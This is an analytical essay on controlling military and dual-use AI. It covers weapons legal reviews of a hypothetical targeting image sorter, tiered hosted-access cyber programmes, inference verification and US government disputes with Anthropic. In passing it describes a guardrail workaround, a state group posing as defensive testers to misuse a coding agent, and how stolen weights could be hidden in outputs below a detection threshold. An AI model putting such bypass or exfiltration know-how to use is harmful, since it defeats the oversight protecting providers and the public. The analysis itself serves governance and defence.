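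Hacker and Holweg suggest testing models to determine who is responsible for a harm. If everyone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give it the same input that produced the harm. If the base model behaves properly, the fault probably lies with a later modification. In a longer chain, investigators would need a copy from every stage, which is one reason to support Hacker and Holweg's proposal for a database of models and modifications.

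That method suits accidents, such as a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime. It is less helpful with the military image sorter, which does what the last modifier trained it to do. Investigators with every version could show which contractor trained it to find tanks, but the companies that modified it earlier may have only improved its image recognition.

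## Article 36 weapons reviews as a control on AI-enabled weapons

An armed force that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines is largely out of reach of rules on modification. Its government can still examine the result before anyone uses it, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires most states to do so.

Article 36 of the Protocol, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies whenever a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds it. "Means" roughly covers weapons and equipment, and "method" covers the way forces use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that this is one of the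 few rules in the laws of war that apply in both peacetime and wartime.

### Who reviews weapons

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including China and Russia but not the United States, India or Israel. The United States has nonetheless reviewed new weapons as national policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC argues that every state has an interest in reviewing new weapons because reviews help ensure that its forces can fight lawfully.

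Far fewer states seem to have a regular review procedure. ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, an undated page, reports that "only a few countries" are known to have set up formal procedures, although the parties to the Geneva Conventions had declared that all new weapons should get a "rigorous and multidisciplinary review". The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) also describes review practice as little known.

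There is no official count of states that conduct reviews, because the Protocol doesn't set up a register of reviews. A state doesn't have to publish its findings or even announce that it has done a review. More states could therefore be conducting reviews than the public record suggests, but a state can also have a formal procedure and rarely use it.

### Reviewing the image sorter

Suppose that the armed force with the 70-billion-parameter image sorter belongs to a party to the Protocol. Article 36 doesn't specify how to conduct a review, so the state's lawyers follow the ICRC guide, which draws on the treaty's wording and on what states do in practice. They work through these questions:

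1. **Does any rule ban this particular weapon?** Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, but none bans software that sorts images. The shells that the artillery fires need their own review.
2. **Does it cause unnecessary suffering?** This rule protects combatants from injuries that serve no military purpose. The sorter doesn't affect what kind of wound a shell causes.
3. **Does it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?** This is very unlikely here, unless the sorter directs fire at something like a chemical plant.
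4. **Is it indiscriminate?** A weapon is unlawful if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Almost all of the difficulty with the sorter is here.

If existing rules don't settle the matter, the guide also has reviewers consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, an old safeguard known as the Martens clause.

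Whether the sorter has indiscriminate effects depends on how the armed force expects to use it. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Suppose the sorter scans a city with 20,000 buildings, 50 of which house military units. It flags 95% of the military buildings and 1% of the civilian ones, or about 48 military and 200 civilian buildings.

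A reviewer could reasonably approve the sorter if analysts check every flagged building against other intelligence, because they would then use it mainly to decide where to look. The reviewer should reject a use in which staff fire at whatever the sorter flags, even though the weights are the same, because about four out of five targets will be civilian.

A reviewer can also approve the sorter with conditions. These might restrict it to optical images or require an analyst to confirm each target from a second source. Commanders would then write the conditions into training and orders. Such conditions are much more precise than any control an export official can place on a base model.

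After a state approves the sorter, a commander still has to decide whether each attack is lawful, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders, and the ICRC treats this requirement as a complement to Article 36 in its factsheet on reviews.

### Whether a decision-support model counts

All of this assumes that the sorter needs a review. The sorter is a decision-support model, meaning that it gives people information and leaves the decision to them, and it can't damage anything by itself.

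States define weapons differently. The ICRC guide quotes Australia's definition, which includes "targeting devices" and would probably cover the sorter. It also quotes a definition proposed within the US Department of Defense, which limits weapon systems to components and technologies that directly injure people or damage property and would probably exclude the sorter.

Software that isn't a weapon may still fall under Article 36 as part of a new "method" of warfare. According to the guide, a review should cover how forces will use weapons under their doctrine, tactics and operating procedures. If the artillery staff reorganises its targeting around the sorter, it may have adopted a new method. This seems the better reading for a model that sets the order in which a targeting cell looks at buildings, because its mistakes can determine who gets hit. The argument would be weak for a model that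 only drafts supply requests. Maven's language layer, which helps analysts interpret detections, is harder to classify.

How a state classifies software can greatly affect how much legal review it gets. In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. This is sensible for a microphone that detects propeller noise, but an armed force that classed its image sorter as a sensor could use the same reasoning to skip most of the questions above.

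The boundary may also move after a review. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. But if practice moves towards the new doctrine, software that a lawyer once treated as advisory could become part of a weapon without any change to its code.

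### What test evidence would count

A reviewer of an artillery shell can use firing trials to see how far the shells land from the target. The ICRC guide calls for the same kind of evidence about any weapon, including its accuracy, failure rate and whether its users can limit its effects. A reviewer of the sorter would need tests that match the conditions in which the armed force will use it.

General benchmark scores for the base model would help little. Even scores on the right task can mislead if the test images differ from those used in the field. The disaster-mapping model built by Dietrich and colleagues graded damage much less accurately when the later image came from radar. An armed force that tested the sorter on clear days and then relied on radar under cloud would have almost no evidence of how the sorter was performing.

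Rare but serious mistakes need large tests. Suppose the reviewer wants to know how often the sorter labels a hospital as a barracks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If the sorter makes no mistakes on 300 hospitals, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 hospitals without a mistake. The hospitals would also have to resemble those where the armed force expects to fight, and many countries don't have 3,000 hospitals.

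An armed force that uses someone else's base model usually can't find out everything the developer trained it on. The model may already have seen public test images, in which case its score would partly reflect memory. The armed force can avoid this by testing with its own unpublished images. It also needs to test the people who use the sorter, because analysts who catch 95% of its mistakes in a quiet office may catch far fewer when they have only a few seconds for each image. An enemy will also try to fool the sorter with camouflage and decoys, which ordinary test images don't include.

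### When an update needs a new review

The ICRC guide calls for a review when a modification alters a weapon's function and when a weapon that has already passed review is later modified. This rule is much harder to apply to software, because an armed force might retrain an image classifier every month. Repeating the whole review each time would discourage useful corrections, but if nobody checked the updates, the force would soon be using a model different from the one approved.

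An update can also improve a model's overall accuracy while making it worse on the cases where the law is strictest. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them ambulances, the old version labels 900 vehicles correctly, including 48 ambulances. The new version labels 930 correctly, but only 40 of the ambulances. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 7%, while the number of mislabeled ambulances rises from 2 to 10.

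The table applies the guide's approach to several changes to the sorter.

| Change | Is a new review needed? |
|---|---|
| Software runs faster and gives the same answers on the full test set | Probably not |
| Armed force retrains the model on newer images | Yes, if it makes more mistakes about protected people or sites |
| Armed force fine-tunes a different base model for the same job | Yes, because the old test results concern another model |
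| Same weights, but radar images instead of optical ones | Yes, unless the first review covered radar |
| Same weights, but guns fire without an analyst's check | Yes, because the expected use has changed |

A workable solution would be for the first review to set tests and limits that later versions must meet. Engineers could release updates that stayed within those limits and send any others back to the lawyers. This would take much less work than a full review each time, but it depends on the armed force continuing to test the model after it enters service.

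That is far from guaranteed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and lawyers can't reassess a change if nobody notices it. However, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300.

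When an armed force uses a hosted model, the provider could change it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is mostly about keeping these systems available to the military, but reviewers would also learn from this requirement when a system needs another review. This is less of a problem for an armed force that downloads the weights, since its copy stays the same until someone changes it.

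### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has an additional review for weapons that can select their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find possible targets and alert the operator to them.

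Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons designed to use lethal force need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and lawyers must review the weapon at both points. Semi-autonomous weapons and some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive that approval for urgent military need.

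The image sorter would therefore not need the senior approval as long as people select the targets. If the armed force were American and wanted to connect the sorter directly to its guns, it would normally need that approval.

The directive requires developers to test a system again after changes to the way it operates, including changes caused by machine learning. An approved weapon needs new senior approval if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. These rules on updates are more specific than Article 36, but whether a difference is substantial is still a matter of judgment.

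In June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it, so parts of the 2023 version may already be out of date. The update is meant to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", but the memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI in general.

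Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, but accepted that it showed the department was serious about having policies and processes in place. The criticism has some force because the directive is internal policy, which the same department that wants the weapons can revise. But the directive requires officials to examine design and testing before they field an autonomous weapon, whereas Article 36 leaves each state to arrange that examination itself.

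The counter-drone memo points towards quicker reviews. According to a Pentagon press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, lawyers should generally finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Parts of the department must share completed reviews, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who grant approvals must also treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a "corrected copy" of the memo.

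Ten days seems short to review a new system that uses machine learning, even though the period starts only when the lawyers have the information, but it may be plenty for a familiar gun with years of test data. A rule against repeat safety reviews works well when everyone can see that a system is unchanged, which is easier with hardware than with a model that its developer regularly retrains.

### A lawful weapon can still spread

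Weapons reviews have several advantages over the other controls on modification and use. They don't require a new treaty. The duty to conduct them applies to a state's own armed forces, which the EU's AI Act exempts. It applies regardless of the model's size, so it can cover a narrow system built on a few chips. Most importantly, the reviewer knows what the armed force plans to do with the model, while a chip exporter or model developer usually has to guess.

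The same closeness to the armed force is a weakness, because the government that wants the weapon also judges whether it is lawful. A ministry in a hurry could accept inadequate tests or describe the sorter as office software, and no foreign inspector would check. Reviews are therefore most useful in states that want to obey the law but might otherwise break it through carelessness, and they will do little to restrain a government willing to break it deliberately.

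Even an honest review assesses whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. If the armed force retrained the sorter to make half as many mistakes about civilian buildings, the sorter would be easier to approve. The retraining would probably also help the artillery find more enemy units. That would make the sorter more dangerous to the country under attack, but it would not be grounds for rejecting the sorter under Article 36.

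The review also doesn't limit how many others get the same capability. The company that published the base model had no duty to review it, because the Protocol binds states and a general model isn't a weapon. A second armed force can download the model and conduct its own review, or skip it if its state isn't a party to the Protocol. An armed group is unlikely to conduct one. A government needs a review for its own forces to use an image sorter lawfully, but keeping one from a rival requires some form of upstream control or export restriction.

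### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One largely repeats Article 36. Under another, states should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the technology when they develop or buy such weapons. The principles cover proliferation separately from the legal review.

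The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had earlier proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced diplomats to cancel several formal meetings.

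The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states had called for such negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

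The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would make reviews stricter, because lawyers in member states would apply specific bans as well as the general rules on indiscriminate weapons. They would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much, which requires the same kind of test evidence as before. The image sorter would probably fall outside the treaty as long as analysts chose the targets, since the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement.

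## Hosted access: keeping the weights and supervising the use

A weapons review leaves the decision to the government that wants the weapon, while hosted access also gives the model's developer some say.

Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of handing it out, so that they can use its safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. This requires both use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or reverse-engineering it. Use controls don't last long without modification controls, because someone who holds the weights can remove restrictions trained into the model.

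A host keeps several powers that a publisher of weights gives up. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, cutting off a customer and retiring the model. Fine-tuning on the host's servers isn't foolproof, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who used it to strip a closed model of its safety training. But the host can notice such a job and close the account.

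Hosted access is attractive mainly because officials don't have to judge every customer correctly in advance. If a provider misjudges a customer, it can correct the mistake the following week.

### The tiered programmes of 2026

In cybersecurity, providers have set different limits for different customers, because a defender looking for holes in a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. A single refusal policy will either obstruct defenders or help attackers.

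OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones a model fine-tuned to refuse security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Anthropic began more narrowly, giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations under the name Project Glasswing. In June it announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

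Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme in October, with three tiers whose terms appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- **Defense Access** is for security teams and for individuals who prove their identity. They can analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. It allows up to 75 users and requires background checks and company-controlled devices.
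- **Specialized Access** allows up to 25 users, who test systems such as power grids and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under different safeguards on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives these results:

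| Access | Trials blocked, out of 50 | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The same model completed either none of the trials or about two-thirds of them, depending only on the account's permissions. Export controls on weights could not distinguish between accounts in this way. However, the provider ran the test itself, and the test doesn't show how well the blocks work against someone who disguises the task, or how often the wrong applicant gets approved.

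OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier and a Red tier. Blue access made little difference at first. According to OpenAI's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, compared with 2.0% with Blue access. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. For its newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI reduces refusals only for customers with Red approval, and it forbids customers to resell the access.

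These programmes adjust only cyber safeguards, so they don't determine whether an armed force may sort aerial photographs. But in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic wrote that it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities might be passed on or repurposed. By December it had removed that explanation from the page, though it may have kept the policy.

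### The image sorter as a service

If the armed force buys the image sorter as a service under its own name, the provider can see the customer's identity, the pictures and the answers. If the provider also does the fine-tuning, the labelled tanks in the training set would reveal the purpose. The provider doesn't see what happens to a building after the model draws a box around it.

A front company posing as a relief contractor would give away much less, especially if it spread the work among several accounts. Suppose that military vehicles appear in 1% of pictures from genuine relief groups and 1.5% of those from the targeting project. In every 1,000 pictures, a genuine account would send about 10 with vehicles, and one of the project's accounts would send about 15. But about one genuine account in twelve would reach 15 or more by chance, so the provider can't conclude much from one account.

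Together, ten of the project's accounts would include 150 such pictures out of 10,000, where the provider would expect 100. Chance would produce a count that high only about twice in a million times. The excess grows in proportion to the number of pictures, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. To make the comparison, the provider must have kept the records and worked out that the accounts belong together, perhaps from payment details or overlapping pictures.

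Many business customers prefer zero data retention, under which the provider discards each request after processing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that Anthropic ended this for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began keeping data for 30 days. The company said it did so because the most sophisticated misuse extends over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Misuse of stolen credentials is also hard to detect from single requests, since each one can look ordinary.

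In late November 2026, Anthropic released an early version of a compromise, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* in Bloomberg. The customer stores 30 days of requests and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, scans the data periodically. If it finds a possible problem, the customer gets a detailed alert and decides what to do. Anthropic is also alerted but can't see the data behind the alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that staff at the cloud company can't review the conversations either.

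This should work well for a bank with a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would help much less against the targeting project, because the front company would be investigating itself. Anthropic could still question the customer or end the contract after repeated alerts, but with less evidence. Software that scans each customer's storage separately would also miss a project split among ten customers unless it compared their results.

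### Models on the customer's own system

Supervision weakens as the model moves away from the provider's servers, sometimes even when it moves only to a commercial cloud. Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers exempt from data retention. OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its more permissive models where it can't see how they are used, particularly on third-party platforms.

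An armed force may want the model on its own machines, perhaps on a classified network with no outside connection, but the provider can still try to protect the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a method that uses an enclave, a sealed area of memory that the machine's own administrators can't read. The provider ships the weights encrypted and releases the key only after verifying an attestation, a signed statement from the enclave of what software it is running. The weights are decrypted only inside the enclave. Red Hat sells software in this area, so it has an interest in the method. A large model also needs protected GPUs, and a state that physically holds the machine has far more chances to break the protection than a remote customer.

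Even a perfect enclave protects only the weights. The provider still wouldn't know whether the pictures being analyzed came from an earthquake or a battlefield. It could require a new key every month, which would let it withdraw the model within a month instead of within minutes. On a disconnected network, someone would have to carry the key in. Few armed forces would accept targeting software that might stop working during a war because a company declined to renew the key. In practice, a private deployment leaves the provider with a contract and perhaps some protection against copying, and the customer's own lawyers and inspectors have to supervise how the model is used.

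### What an outsider could check

Other governments would have more reason to rely on hosted access if someone besides the provider could check it. There are four claims to check, some much harder to check than others.

| Claim | Method | Readiness | What the checker needs or learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights have not left | Replay answers to limit how much hidden data they carry | Tested on open models of up to 30 billion parameters | Weights, requests and answers |
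| The declared model answered | Replay the request with the same random seed | Works in tests, if the checker has the weights | Weights, requests and answers |
| The logs are complete | Signed logs, compared with network traffic and power use | Some components exist, but the full system is undeveloped | Workloads and activity at the data centre |
| Customer checks took place | Audits, test applications and staff interviews | Possible now | Customers' identities and the vetting methods |

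Replaying works because the randomness in a model's answers is reproducible. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe how common software chooses each token. The model gives every candidate a probability *p*. The software generates a random number *g* for each candidate from a seed and picks the candidate with the highest total:

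score = log *p* + *g*

Suppose "building" has a probability of 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.4, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are −0.41 and −0.02, so the model outputs "vehicle". A checker with the same weights, request and seed should get "vehicle" too. If the server had sent "building", the mismatch would show that something was wrong. Small rounding differences between runs can flip a near-tie, so the checker has to allow for some mismatches. Replaying an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker can process the whole answer at once.

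One version of this method can detect within 300 tokens whether a provider has substituted a compressed copy of the model. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model on the scale of Llama 2. Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but a dishonest provider could write any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. A checker can also compare many answers statistically with a trusted reference, but this shows only that the service behaves like the declared model on average.

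Rinberg and colleagues mainly want to stop theft. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, but doing so means changing some of the tokens, and a replay can detect the changes. In their best result, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. The time needed to steal a model this way is roughly:

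days = size of the model / (daily traffic × share that can carry hidden data)

A model of 1,000 gigabytes on servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take 200 days to steal instead of one. The image sorter takes up only 140 gigabytes, so with the same traffic stealing it would take 28 days. The method also doesn't cover stolen backups or copies made before monitoring began.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concerns false alarms in monitors of this kind. A monitor that ran an ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate every hour would raise a false alarm about every four days. Anytime-valid tests keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however often the monitor checks.

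Proving that a log is complete is harder. Each entry can include a short fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting an entry from the middle is detectable, and a secure chip can sign the entries, but neither step proves that every request was logged. Baker and colleagues propose using power sensors or network taps to check whether a data centre's declared work adds up to what its chips could have done. They also consider chips that record traces of their own activity, which would give the most detail, but a state may not trust the chips' supplier.

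Even good accounting could miss a lot of image sorting. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so at the speed assumed earlier, one chip could process nearly 250 million tokens a day. Accounts that balanced to within 1% could leave about 2.5 million tokens per chip unaccounted for each day, enough for 2,500 pictures. Such accounting could expose a large secret training run, but a targeting cell's requests could easily fall within the margin of error.

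An auditor could check whether a provider vetted its customers by reading a sample of customer files, interviewing staff and submitting test applications that ought to fail, but no mathematical test could confirm it. The audit would show that the provider had asked for registration papers, though a well-prepared front company would have them. Anthropic also relies on customers' own statements that they meet some of its security requirements.

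The service could pass all four checks while helping to choose targets, because the right model could be answering a fully logged request from a customer with valid paperwork.

### Who can verify whom

Most verification in hosted access consists of the provider checking its customers. A foreign state that suspects the provider's own country of using the image sorter for targeting can't use the provider's identity checks to find out. It has to trust both the company and the government that has power over it.

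A developer's control over access can be hard to separate from its government's. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the Trump administration approved the roughly 20 initial customers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). American officials also help review Anthropic's top tier. A close ally may find this reassuring, but a rival would see the United States approving access for its own friends.

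The technical checks don't remove this problem, because replaying an answer requires the weights, and no US company would give those to a Chinese inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both states have physically secured, so that an inspector could run the comparison without taking anything away. They still list building these clusters as an unsolved problem. Until the clusters exist, "verifiable" fairly describes what a provider can do with its customers but overstates what a foreign government can confirm.

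### Privacy, dependence and power

Courts can also obtain user requests that a provider stores for safety. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a copyright case in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. Companies with confidential legal or medical material and ordinary users both have reason to object to this storage.

Providers reply that they can monitor use without reading customers' data. Tetali's OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that encryption and attestation can strengthen privacy and safety together. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI is previewing a system that combines safety monitoring with zero data retention. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide requests from the company while its model processes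 them.

This is a good answer to the fear that employees will read private material, although users must still trust the chip maker, the network operators and the monitoring software. But it makes mistakes harder to correct, because someone usually has to look at the content to tell wrongly flagged customers from hostile ones.

Dependence is the more serious objection for most governments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the country where a model is produced can end access to it within days, citing a US directive in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Few countries can respond by training their own leading model, because the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

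Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, local control over where models run, regional cooperation, and open-weight models as a fallback. Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones in some fields. In a joint British and American test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Guarantees of access also depend on the producing country's government honouring them in a crisis.

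This objection has no complete reply, because the power to withdraw service is what makes hosted access a control. A hospital may accept the risk of losing service, but an armed force that expects to fight without American approval would probably choose a worse model that it owns. Some of the customers who most need supervision are therefore likely to avoid hosted access.

Hosted access also leaves a few companies deciding who gets important capabilities, a concern that *Structured access* addressed in 2022. The companies disagree on how to decide. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts OpenAI's plan to offer its cyber models to vetted offices at every level of government with Anthropic's much smaller group of partners. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told her that the company shouldn't be among the "sole determinants"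 of who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw cyber access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Hosted access spreads capabilities more widely than keeping a dangerous model inside the company would, but that doesn't help a customer whose application the company wrongly refuses. Toh and Jain would have public bodies such as national AI safety institutes run the access tiers, with the strongest models reserved for vetted organisations. This could make a refusal easier for domestic customers to challenge. For customers abroad, Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body that would publish common criteria, but it would have no obvious way to make a provider or its government follow them.

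## Who decides the terms of hosted access: two disputes between Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic can withdraw a customer's cyber access at its own discretion, but it also has to obey the US government. It clashed with the government twice in 2026. In June, the government cut off foreign users whom Anthropic was willing to serve. The other dispute began in 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in ways that Anthropic refused to allow.

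### The letter of 12 June

A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered users in every country, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

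Press reports traced the letter to a US company that had told officials about a way around the models' safety guardrails. Anyone who used this workaround could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That letter didn't mention Fable 5, but National Law Review reports that Fable returned with additional safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. Later in July, Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions. The government never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, where US agencies print their rules.

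### Treating access as an export

The first letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the rule on military-intelligence end uses, which lets BIS notify a company that a particular export needs a licence.

According to the Mondaq analysis, the government had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, or access to one as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had controlled weights, which stay on the provider's server when a foreign customer uses an API.

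BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let BIS regulate remote access. The bill is weak evidence about existing law, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, but the three opinions are stronger evidence.

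Another problem is that the law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the government exceeded its powers.

The government had some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group disguised its work as defensive security testing to get Anthropic's coding agent to carry it out, and used the agent against roughly 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it hosted the model, but its supervision had not prevented the group from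 using the model.

Even so, the letter covered far more people than those who posed the risk, since it applied to every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for. Because Anthropic couldn't separate those people from its other users, a rule about military intelligence was in effect a temporary ban on two models. The hospital in Warsaw could at least have used a closed model through an API under the AI Diffusion Rule, but under the June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it that access.

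BIS could have imposed a narrower control. The Mondaq analysis suggests publishing an entry on the control list with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government. Publishing an entry would have taken longer than sending a letter, which matters if someone has just found a way around the guardrails.

### The contract with the Pentagon

The second dispute was over what the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could do with a model it already had. Northern District of California Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

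US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon got a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

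That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

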